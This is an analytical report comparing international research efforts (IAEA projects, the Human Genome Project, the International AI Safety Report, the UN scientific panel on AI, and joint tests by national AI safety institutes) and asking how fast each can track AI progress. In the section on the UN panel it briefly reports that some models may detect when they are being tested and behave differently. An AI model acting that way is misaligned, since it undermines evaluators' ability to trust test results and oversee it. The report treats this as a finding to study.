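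The list of methods has grown, but the older ones are still in use. Researchers train neural networks as surrogates, which are fast approximations of simulations that would otherwise take weeks or months, and they use reinforcement learning to control the fuel inside a machine. Individual models become outdated faster than methods do. Newer work may well have overtaken the winning entries of the 2023 competition, but the problem they addressed is still unsolved. Nobody can yet reliably predict disruptions on new and more powerful machines early enough to prevent them.

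The data hardly ages, because a record of what happened inside MAST doesn't depend on which model analyses it. Better AI can even make old material more valuable. Scientists noted faulty sensors and failed attempts in handwritten and typed logbooks, which were of little use to the AI methods of 2022. The project's objectives mention experiments, simulations and images but not logbooks. Language models may now make the logbooks searchable, although poor labelling and intellectual property are still obstacles.

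Common formats should last too. The Data Lake's developers are basing their terms on the data dictionary of ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, so that laboratories name the same quantity in the same way. A standard like this becomes more useful as more laboratories adopt it, which happens slowly.

Trained people fall somewhere in between. The project held an AI school in Trieste in May 2023, and the IAEA supported summer schools at the College of William & Mary in Virginia in 2024 and 2025. According to *Open FAIR Fusion*, the curriculum there builds on classes in databases, applied machine learning and Bayesian reasoning. Statistics will remain valuable. Coding agents can now do much of the programming, so some of that training may lose its value, but somebody still has to notice when an agent has misread a sensor.

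All this only partly justifies the slow format. Data that arrives two years late is still good, but researchers have done without it for two years, and the loss grows as the models that could have been trained on it improve. Faster AI progress is therefore a reason to speed up even the parts of a project that do not go out of date.

### Computer security for AI in nuclear plants

A second project deals with AI's risks, so it is closer to the concerns of people who want an IAEA for AI. The agency approved it on 30 April 2025, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies*. An IAEA (2026) list of new projects gives 30 November 2025 as the deadline for proposals. That is seven months after approval, longer than F13022 took to get from approval to its first meeting.

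The project page gives no planned end date. Five years is still a normal length for new projects. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA seeks research proposals to develop smart biomaterials for health care* describes another recent one of that length. If the security project starts in 2026 and takes the usual three to five years, it will end between 2029 and 2031, and the final publication could come later.

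Nuclear operators increasingly use AI to detect threats, monitor equipment and respond to incidents. The project will look for weaknesses in these systems, including data that an attacker could manipulate during development or use, and algorithms whose results are hard to explain. Participants are to develop protective measures, AI-based tools for assessing security, and staff training. The IAEA wants plants and countries to become "informed consumers" of AI.

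Some of these questions will still matter when the project reports its results. A plant will need to know where a model's training data came from and who could have altered it, whatever kind of model it buys. Operators will also need rules on which decisions a system may make on its own. And nuclear plants change slowly, so a model installed in 2027 could still be running when the results come out.

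A catalogue of specific weaknesses goes out of date much faster. Tests designed for a narrow program that flags odd sensor readings may miss what can go wrong with a general-purpose model that reads instructions, writes code and operates other software. Similarly, an AI-based assessment tool built on a 2026 model could be far behind what attackers are using by 2030. The project description concentrates on securing AI inside plants and does not mention attackers who use AI themselves. If the group waits for its final document before advising plants on either subject, much of the advice will already be old when it is published. Yearly progress reports would help only if the agency turned them into interim guidance.

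In 2016 the agency launched a project in this field that produced something more durable. It focused on analysing computer security incidents at nuclear facilities, where an attacker can falsify what operators see in the control room so that they react to a situation that does not exist. The participants wanted software to catch the small irregularities that such an attack leaves behind. They used a simulator to generate data for training and evaluating machine-learning models, according to the IAEA's *Improving computer security anomaly detection techniques through coordinated research projects*. The IAEA's *CRP Success Story* describes the simulated plant, named Asherah, as one of the project's key outputs.

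A simulator stays useful longer than the detectors that people train on it. Researchers can test a new detector against the same attack, or try a new attack on the same plant, without waiting for another international project. The new group could similarly build a test plant with AI systems in it and replace those systems as better ones appear. Its plans for assessment tools and shared evaluation frameworks would allow this.

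### Sharing knowledge to prevent a race

The practical case for slow research projects is that they share data and skills, but there is also a political case. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) argue that a leading state can sometimes persuade a rival to stay out of a dangerous technology race by sharing other technical discoveries with it. Their example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA helps to provide that access.

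Stafford and Trager model a race between two states, one of which is G discoveries ahead. In each period, a state can pay for research. If it does, it makes a discovery with probability ν, but it may also cause an accident that harms both sides. Any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that gives its owner a lasting advantage and does lasting harm to the other state.

Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays at G. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends for good and both go back to the non-cooperative outcome, usually a race. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Both face a lower risk of accidents, because only the leader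 experiments and it shares only what it has already tried.

Paying the laggard money often fails where sharing knowledge works. With payments alone, the leader would pull further ahead each year, until the laggard had no realistic chance of catching up and the leader had no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing earlier, while it still can. The leader foresees that too, so the two never reach a deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to race to remain credible.

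In some cases, the gap also has to be the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the deal holds only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it might win. With a gap of three or more, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries because it will probably win anyway. When they make losing the race less harmful in this example, no gap works because the leader has too little to fear from racing.

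Does the shared knowledge have to be current? In the model it is old by design. When the leader makes its newest discovery, the one it hands over is G discoveries older. Since a discovery takes 1/ν periods on average, the average age of what the laggard receives is

T = G / ν

In the example above, G is 2 and ν is 0.4, so the laggard receives knowledge that is on average five periods old, and the deal still holds. Some delay is even useful, because it gives the leader time to find out what is dangerous.

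If the delay is fixed and the technology speeds up, the gap grows, because it equals the leader's rate of discovery times the delay (G = νT). If an agency always takes five periods to pass something on and the leader starts making discoveries twice as fast, the gap grows from two to four. In the example, the leader would then do better to stop sharing. (A change in ν also shifts the range of gaps at which sharing works, so the numbers are only an illustration.) The agency can pass on old knowledge, but it has to do so as fast as the leader makes new discoveries. A five-year research cycle with a long publication delay could meet that condition in a field that moves steadily, but in AI the gap would widen with every speed-up.

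A second, more important assumption in the model is that a discovery never loses its value. Once both states have it, each earns half its benefit in every later period. That is roughly true of a reactor design, which still produces electricity after newer designs appear, but much less true of an AI model. A state has little reason to give up research in exchange for a system that a free alternative will match within months. Data, testing methods and safety techniques hold their value longer, so they would be better to offer in such a deal, provided that the laggard could not get them elsewhere.

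The model does suit a slow agency in one respect, because sharing on a fixed schedule can work without fast inspections. Stafford and Trager also tried a version in which the laggard could do research in secret, and another in which the leader could hide its discoveries and handed one over every K periods. In each version the deal survives for some values, even though one side cannot check on the other at all. But discoveries come at random times, so under a fixed schedule the gap drifts and the deal may eventually collapse.

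The nuclear record is encouraging but disputed. States without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet drafts of the treaty, and accepted the final version in 1968 only after the superpowers added guarantees on peaceful technology. But Stafford and Trager cite studies which found that states that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons. One of these studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

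American and Chinese laboratories share fusion data in F13022, but neither country has promised to give up anything in return, and the IAEA cannot threaten to withhold what it intends to make widely available. An AI agency that wanted to keep states out of a race would need to control something they valued and could not download. A few companies currently own most of what fits that description.

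## The Human Genome Project: coordinated research while the tools improved exponentially

The Human Genome Project is the best-known example of a long international research project that kept pace with a technology that was improving exponentially. It took 13 years, more than twice as long as the IAEA's fusion project will take, and still finished early. Its main goal was to sequence human DNA, or read the order of its roughly three billion chemical units, called bases.

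### A plan that relied on better tools

In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended a 15-year project costing about $200 million a year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy began it in 1990 and aimed to finish by the end of 2005. Scientists in some 18 countries took part in the wider effort, according to the Department of Energy's *Research Goals*. Twenty centres in six countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and China) sequenced the human genome.

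The planners knew that the methods of 1990 were too slow and expensive, and they counted on better ones. In May 1998 the project was halfway through its schedule and had decoded only about 3% of the genome, as CBS News reported. That sounds like failure, but it was roughly what the plan implied. Collins and Galas (1993), in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, had set a target of 50 million bases a year by 1998, and assumed that capacity would grow exponentially. If output starts at r bases a year and doubles every D years, a genome of W bases takes

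T = D × log₂(1 + W ln 2 / (rD))

years to sequence. At a constant 50 million bases a year, three billion bases would take 60 years. If output doubles every year, they take 5.4 years, and if it doubles every six months, 3.2. The actual project needed about five years from that point.

The cost of sequencing one base also fell, from about $2 when the project's pilot phase began around 1996 to 20–30 cents by March 1999, according to MIT News' *Whitehead receives $35m for genome project's next phase*. It halved about once a year. METR's time horizons currently double more than three times as often, so the genome project's tools improved more slowly than AI does now.

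Sequencing came closer to that speed after the project ended. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that a second reference genome would have cost about $50 million in 2003. A lower-quality draft cost about $14 million in 2006 and less than $1,500 by late 2015, so the price halved every eight or nine months. The later drafts were easier to produce partly because laboratories could compare them with the project's reference sequence.

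### How the project adapted

The project's final goal stayed the same while almost everything else changed. Better equipment did not make earlier results obsolete, because a base is the same whichever machine reads it. The centres also shared an accuracy standard of no more than one error in 10,000 bases, whatever equipment they used.

The goal did leave some room for judgement, because a "finished" sequence could still have gaps where the technology of the time could not read the DNA reliably. The 2003 version covered 92% of the genome, according to NHGRI, and another consortium filled the remaining gaps only in 2022. If the planners had insisted on every base, the project might have run many years late.

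NIH and the Department of Energy rewrote their plans as they went along. They replaced the first five-year plan after three years because some techniques had improved in ways nobody could have anticipated in 1990. The revision also dropped the goal of training 600 people a year, which had turned out to be unrealistic because too few institutions could teach that many. A third plan followed in 1998.

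The centres kept the same basic chemistry throughout but replaced the enzymes, dyes, software and machines around it. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos (2003), in *The Human Genome Project*, recall that the new sequencing machines of 1999 performed poorly for their first few months in large-scale use. But by January 2000 the 20 centres were together reading 1,000 bases a second, while even the best-equipped laboratories of the mid-1980s had managed only about 1,000 a day.

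The project also shortened the time between producing data and sharing it. Under a 1991 policy, laboratories had six months to release their data. In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda and agreed that centres should put assembled stretches of DNA longer than one or two thousand bases into public databases within 24 hours, usually long before any journal article appeared. This agreement became known as the Bermuda Principles.

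*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea of rapid data sharing to biologists who studied a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. Two of them, John Sulston in England and Robert Waterston in St. Louis, had found that it helped distant laboratories check quality and avoid repeating each other's work. In human genetics, rapid sharing also made it harder to patent genes whose function nobody yet knew.

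Some centres never tried to release data daily, and even Sulston's and Waterston's laboratories sometimes fell short. Maxson Jones and colleagues describe the daily-release rule as partly an aspiration, which may have helped it survive, because countries with conflicting patent policies could join without changing their laws. Still, most users received the sequence piece by piece before 2003, so a researcher looking for a particular gene waited far less than 13 years.

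### Celera and the new timetable

On 9 May 1998 the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer (1998) and the geneticist J. Craig Venter announced a new company, later named Celera Genomics, that would substantially complete the human sequence within three years. They expected it to have more sequencing capacity than all existing laboratories combined. They estimated the cost at perhaps $200 million. The public project's $3 billion cost is not quite a fair comparison, because it also covered maps, new technology, other organisms and research on ethics, and because Celera used many of the public project's resources.

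The public project mapped the genome before sequencing known regions of it, while Celera planned to break up the whole genome, sequence random pieces and use computers to put them in order. Celera promised to make its data public, but every three months instead of every day, and it planned to sell database subscriptions and patent some genes. The public project's leaders thought scientists might therefore have to pay for full access to the human genome.

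The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funded Sulston's Sanger Centre, reacted within four days by doubling the centre's share of the work to one third of the genome and adding £110 million over seven years (Wellcome Trust, 1998). That autumn the US agencies brought the planned completion date forward by two years and added an intermediate goal, a "working draft" covering at least 90% of the genome with more gaps and errors than the finished sequence.

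In February 1999, when the centres had sequenced less than 15% of the genome, Francis Collins, who led the project at NIH, proposed finishing the draft another 18 months earlier. Earlier attempts to increase output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed, and this plan needed roughly a tenfold increase within months. The centres' directors were worried but agreed. In March NHGRI awarded $81.6 million to three American centres, and the Wellcome Trust made £48 million available to the Sanger Centre for the next 12 months.

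| Plan or result | Working draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 plan | – | 2005 |
| Autumn 1998 plan | December 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 plan | Spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |
| Result | 26 June 2000 | 14 April 2003 |

Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who led the project at its three main funders, wrote afterwards that it had beaten every deadline. That is a little generous, since the Sanger Centre had promised the draft by February 2000 in *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000* (1999). But the delay of a few months was small compared with the 18 months that the new plan had saved. The public project and Celera announced their drafts jointly and published them simultaneously in February 2001. The whole project cost the United States $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, somewhat less than planned, according to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes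 Human Genome Project* (2003).

Accounts differ on how much of the speed-up was due to Celera. Project leaders credited the efficiency of the pilot phase, while some researchers thought the race also played a part, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule*. Both probably contributed. Sulston, Waterston and others had been calling for a faster programme since the mid-1990s, and by 1999 the technology was ready. But the funders brought the deadlines forward only after they had a competitor. Without one, the project might well have kept to a slower schedule than its tools allowed.

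### Fixed and moving targets

The human genome stayed the same throughout the project, so its sequence would be equally useful whether a laboratory read it in 1995 or 2003. Each improvement in the tools brought the end of the project closer. By contrast, the results of a study of what current AI models can do become more outdated as the models improve.

Faster progress helps a project with a fixed target and hurts one with a moving target, even if both have equally good staff and equally long schedules. In the example above, shortening the doubling time from a year to six months cut the time needed to sequence the genome from 5.4 years to 3.2. With the same change, the capability of AI models would grow 64-fold instead of eightfold before a three-year study of them was published.

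Some AI research has nearly fixed targets. The time a skilled person needs for a task does not change when a company releases a new model. An international project could replace METR's estimates by timing thousands of professionals on work that takes them days or weeks. That would be slow and expensive, but the results could be used for many generations of models. Shared scientific data, such as the fusion records, have the same advantage.

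The Bermuda rule would not suit all such datasets. If a project published its test questions every day, AI companies could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would lose their meaning. The project could publish its methods and summary results quickly but would have to keep many of the questions secret.

Measurement methods also outlast individual models, but their test tasks can become too easy for newer models. A project that develops these methods should therefore expect to replace the tasks several times, much as the genome centres replaced their machines.

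Verification hardware is a harder case. Suppose a project set out to build a device that lets inspectors confirm how a data centre is using its chips without revealing a company's secrets. The purpose would stay the same for years, and better AI might help engineers design the device. But new chips could require new versions, and a state that wanted to cheat would look for ways around the device, a problem the Human Genome Project did not face.

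Other questions have answers that keep changing: which model is the most capable, how much it could help someone build a weapon, or whether its safeguards can withstand the latest attacks. A long project on any of these can still be worthwhile if researchers repeat the same measurement every few months and publish each round, because the series shows how fast the answers are changing.

Very fast progress in tools can cause trouble even when the target is fixed, as the genome centres found with their 1999 machines. A better AI model could come out before a research team using AI has finished testing the last one, and the team may sometimes do better to skip a generation.

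### Money and control

The project's American funding averaged about $200 million a year in 1991 dollars, compared with roughly €7 million a year for all of the IAEA's coordinated research projects. The genome centres could therefore buy better machines as they appeared, which a group on a typical IAEA contract can't do.

The money also gave the funders control. NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90% of the human sequencing, so they could insist on common rules without a treaty. Germany, France and Japan had to find exceptions to their own data policies, and China could join in 1999 only if it accepted the Bermuda Principles. NIH supported centres that did well and phased out those that fell behind. Staff tracked each centre's output every week and were prepared to give unfinished work to another centre.

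This control made it possible to concentrate the work, and by 1999 five large centres were doing most of it. Their leaders had a weekly conference call, so most changes needed agreement only among a few people who already knew each other. An IAEA project has much less power to make a slow participant hurry or leave, because its members fund most of their own research.

Collins and colleagues believe that the project would have worked less well if they had first tried to organise it through heads of state and health ministers. Its success is therefore good evidence that international research can keep up with fast-improving tools, but weaker evidence that a treaty-based body could do so. In AI, a public funder would also have less control than NIH and the Wellcome Trust had, because private companies pay for the most advanced models. The funder would have the most influence over work that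 companies have little reason to fund, such as timing thousands of people on long tasks and publishing the results.

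## International scientific reports on AI

AI changes while people are still writing reports about it. The International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel both try to tell governments where AI stands. Neither can inspect companies or make rules. They assess and summarise other people's research, so they can publish without any state giving up powers. If even they fall behind, an agency that needs states' consent to do its work will probably fall further behind.

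### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments agreed to support a shared scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs it. An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out six months later. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), was published on 29 January 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025). The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

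The reports cover general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and they recommend no policies. Independent experts write them, with staff from the British government's AI Security Institute and from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. About 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominate advisers, who comment on a full draft. Senior scientists, companies and civil society groups also comment on it. The writers accept the comments they find convincing. Bengio has the final responsibility, and no government can block a sentence.

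The evidence in the first edition goes up to 5 December 2024, eight weeks before publication. In those eight weeks OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3. It scored well above any earlier model in programming, abstract reasoning and science, and beat many human experts on some tests. One of the results was on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach.

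It was too late to rewrite the chapters, so Bengio added a two-page note at the front, asking readers to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since he and his colleagues assessed its risks. He also concluded from the results that giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem might overcome limits that had held back earlier models. The conclusion was sound, and in October 2025 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers now trained all the major general-purpose models to reason in this way.

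Bengio could add the note at the last minute because he did not need 30 governments to agree on its wording. But he could write little about what o3 meant in practice, because OpenAI had not released the model and nothing was publicly known about how it performed on real work.

### How old the evidence gets

The second edition uses evidence published before December 2025 and came out about nine weeks after that cut-off. This is a short delay for a review with more than 100 contributors. Under the two doubling times used earlier, METR's time horizons grow only 1.2-fold (seven months) or 1.5-fold (3.6 months) in nine weeks.

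Governments keep using an edition until the next one arrives, however. If the writers stop collecting evidence L months before publication and publish every P months, the evidence is L + P months old just before the next edition. With a doubling time of D months, AI capability has by then grown by a factor of

growth since the cut-off = 2^((L + P) / D)

For a yearly report with a two-month lag, that growth is fourfold at the slower rate and 15-fold at the faster one. Cutting review from two months to one would only reduce the 15-fold growth to 12-fold. Publishing every four months instead would reduce it to about threefold. A body that wants to stay current should therefore publish more often before it tries to review faster, especially as rushed reviews miss more mistakes.

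In the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Bengio wrote that AI was moving too quickly "for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that significant changes could happen within months or even weeks. This short report, published in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

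The updates were useful but unevenly spaced. The first update came more than eight months after the first full edition, and both came in the four months before the next edition. The team had begun work on that next edition in February 2025, almost as soon as the first edition was out, so it presumably had little time for anything else.

### How the capability statements aged

Each report gives AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The table combines the figures from the Safety Report's publications with those from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

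| Best score on | Around January 2025 | August–October 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from over 100 fields) | 5–8% | about 26% | 45% |
| FrontierMath (problems that take experts hours or days) | 10–19% | about 25% | 88% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | about 75% | 85% | about 95% |

The first column gives ranges because the sources disagree. Bengio and colleagues put the best FrontierMath score at the start of 2025 at about 10%, and the UN panel put it at 19%, perhaps because they counted different models or versions of the test. This difference is small compared with the later rise in scores. A government official who read in October 2025 that the best models solved a quarter of these problems would have had a badly outdated figure by the following spring.

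Statements about what AI cannot do are even riskier. The second edition, from February 2026, lists five things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. One was to carry out projects of several days independently. By November the longest time horizons of public models exceeded three working days. METR's tasks are tidier than most real projects, so this doesn't fully refute the statement, but it clearly made the statement much weaker within the year. Another was to solve mathematical and scientific problems that need new insight or long chains of reasoning. The FrontierMath scores show that this item quickly went out of date.

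A third item on the same list has held up much better. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI performs worse in languages with little text online than in English. In July the United Nations panel cited recent studies that found these gaps are not narrowing. Companies have less reason to work on this weakness, and data in small languages is scarce. A yearly report is fast enough to track such a problem.

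Scientific caution adds to the delay. The second edition says that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with little supervision doubles about every seven months. METR had already suggested a faster rate well before the evidence cut-off. The UN panel gave a range of four to seven months in July 2026, and METR's November estimate was faster still. Reviewers reasonably prefer a well-established trend to a recent one based on a few models, but when progress is speeding up, this preference makes the official figure too slow.

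### The United Nations panel

The UN took longer to start. In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to setting up a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025 after negotiations between governments and wider consultations (Onmanorama, 2026). Guterres announced its 40 members some months later and presented their preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations press release, 2026).

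The panel's preliminary report came about 21 months after the political commitment, compared with six months for the Safety Report's interim version. More than half of those 21 months passed before the panel legally existed. Once the members were in place, they finished the report within months. Its benchmark figures run to spring 2026, so it was at least as current at publication as either edition of the Safety Report.

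The slow start allowed a wider membership. The 40 scientists and other experts come from every region, including countries such as Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis that have no part in developing the leading models. The panel also covers a much wider range of subjects, including farming, schools, elections, children's rights and the environment as well as dangerous capabilities. The General Assembly excluded military uses of AI from the panel's mandate, which is a large gap if the panel is to grow into something like the IAEA.

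The panel concluded in its preliminary report that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. According to the report, models now score almost perfectly on many tests, so the tests no longer separate a good model from a better one. Some models have memorised the answers, and others may detect when they are being tested and behave differently. The companies that build the models also design most of the safety tests and largely choose which results to share with governments.

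The panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from laws to voluntary company commitments. It found that they are fragmented and that there is rarely evidence of whether they work in practice. Most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to follow the changes. The panel also argued that institutions designed to oversee fixed models, or software with a person checking each step, are poorly suited to overseeing AI agents.

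This part of the case is plausible but harder to test. The panel says there is little evidence on how well the existing instruments work. Researchers can measure how fast time horizons double, but nobody has a comparable measure for governance, so it is hard to tell how far behind governments are or whether they are catching up.

Both groups of scientists describe the resulting problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for good evidence, it may arrive too late to help. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", UN News (2026) reported.

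### From Geneva to a one-year deadline

Five days after the launch, governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue as a pair, with the scientists assessing the evidence and the member states discussing what to do about it. According to UN News' *AI explained*, the panel's role is "scientific rather than regulatory".

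Because of the five-day gap, delegates had fresh evidence but their governments had little time to study it. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres used the meeting to announce a pledge on child safety, a global fund for AI, a network to help countries build their expertise, and an initiative on AI's environmental impact. States and companies can choose whether to join these initiatives, which do not limit what anyone may build.

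Guterres went further in November with his call for a risk framework within a year. He wants it to include all countries, Euronews reported.

A year is very short by the UN's standards. Governments needed 11 months to turn the compact's commitment into a resolution setting up a panel that can only advise. A framework that restricted companies or let outsiders inspect them would be far more contentious. Guterres is also stepping down, so his successor would have to see the negotiations through. Voluntary principles look feasible by late 2027, but a treaty does not.

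A year is still a long time in AI, so the timing of the panel's next report matters. If it came out too late in 2027 to influence the talks, negotiators would be relying on benchmark figures about 18 months old, or five doublings at the current rate. The panel plans to publish short thematic briefs between reports, as the Safety Report does. Its first listed topics include child safety, the environment and how well governance instruments work. A regular brief on the capabilities of the newest models would do more to keep negotiators up to date.

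### Speed, breadth and political acceptance

In August 2024, before either body had published a full report, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argued that no single institution could do all of this well. The paper came from a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative.

They saw several conflicts between desirable goals. Including more countries makes governments more likely to accept the findings but slows the work. A report limited to the dangers of advanced AI can be produced quickly but may frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the benefits. Relying strictly on peer-reviewed research improves rigour but excludes the newest results, many of which companies keep to themselves. Letting officials help draft a report makes them more likely to use it but also raises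 the risk that they will weaken it.

The best-known example of heavy government involvement is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write its reports, but representatives of 195 states approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which gives the findings great political weight. A full assessment cycle takes five to seven years. The climate warms by only a fraction of a degree in that time, so most findings are still sound when they appear, but an AI report on the same schedule would be badly out of date.

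Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with member states closely involved, as in the IPCC. A separate body of independent scientists would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. The two would share advisers and events, but the scientists could publish without waiting for the UN report. They considered three permanent hosts for the scientists' report: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. The institutes have the closest contact with the technology, but they represent few countries.

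Pouget and colleagues also looked at a model from the nuclear field, the UN's scientific committee on radiation. The committee asks governments for data and for comments on its drafts, but does not need their approval. The researchers doubted that this lighter role for governments would suit AI. Radiation science is relatively stable, and the committee stays away from economic benefits and safety standards, whereas AI affects both economic interests and security.

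The UN chose something closer to the radiation committee than to the IPCC. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, decide the content themselves, and need only broad agreement, which explains how they could publish so soon after their appointment. But no government has committed itself to their findings, so the report largely lacks the political weight that was supposed to justify a slower UN process. Pouget and colleagues had warned of this outcome. They also feared that a scientist-led UN report would dilute the discussion of AI's dangers. That has only partly happened, since the preliminary report says a great deal about other subjects but also covers cyberattacks and loss of control at some length.

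The split by subject happened when Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second edition to risks at the frontier of AI and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to complement the UN panel. Both bodies now aim to publish a yearly report with shorter papers in between, so the planned split by speed did not happen.

Coordination should be easy, since Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. At least two of the senior advisers to the second edition also sit on the panel, and the panel's report cites the Safety Report repeatedly. But because the two bodies rely on many of the same people and much of the same data, including METR's, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had worked separately.

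Political acceptance is weakest in the United States, where the leading companies are based. The first edition's advisory panel included an official from the US Department of Commerce. The second edition lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated advisers. Two Americans sit on the UN panel, but they do not represent their government. Even so, the second edition came out on schedule, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. A scientific report can be produced without the US government's support, which an inspectorate would need.

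Disagreement need not delay a report. Ireland's representative objected that the general tone of the 2024 interim version was "excessively negative". The dissent was published and the report went ahead. Under the IPCC's rules, the same objection could have led to a long negotiation over wording.

### Stable categories and hidden models

These reports are good at establishing which risks deserve attention. Both editions of the Safety Report divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and most of the risks under those headings are the same, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and job losses. A ministry that organised its work around the 2025 list would have had little reason to reorganise it in 2026. The reports also show where experts disagree and where evidence is missing. These disagreements and gaps change more slowly than test scores.

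The reports listed cyberattacks as a risk all along, but the severity of a listed risk can change quickly. In January 2025 Bengio said AI could do cybersecurity tasks of low and medium complexity. The second edition reported that an AI agent in a competition had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Two months after that, Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The United Nations panel reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025, after they began using advanced models to look for them. A government that relied on the latest edition to judge the urgency of cyberattacks would have underestimated it.

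Unreleased models are the largest gap in these reports. The Safety Report is based on published sources, without access to classified or confidential data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only internally. The UN panel described Mythos, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations, but it drew largely on what Anthropic had chosen to publish. Even a monthly report based on public sources would miss a model that its developer had not disclosed.

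Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries collect test results and usage data from companies, remove the sensitive details and pass the rest to scientists. They thought national AI safety institutes were well placed to do this because their staff already work with the companies directly.

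## Joint tests of AI models by national safety institutes

National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Since 2024, several of them have run tests together. Laboratories in different countries work on the same question, as they do in an IAEA coordinated research project. But no treaty governs these joint tests, and the institutes have published their first results within months instead of years.

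### The network and its change of name

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. On 21 November, ten institutes and government offices met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists as members Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026.

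In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The legal news service MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain took over as coordinator.

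The American institute had by then become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. The members' daily work probably changed less than the name, because they had focused on testing methods from the start.

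The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, with companies and civil society groups, and published its first guidance on good testing practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members next want to agree on further guidance, especially for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

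### The pilot of 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, before the network's official launch. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on school mathematics problems and reading comprehension. The American institute also tested it in 14 languages. The institutes knew that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones, but they wanted to find out whether all three would get the same result.

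On the mathematics problems, Singapore first measured a score of 89.9% and the United States 96.4%. Technical staff met weekly, shared their code and read through the model's answers together. The gap came from different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final answer from the text. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

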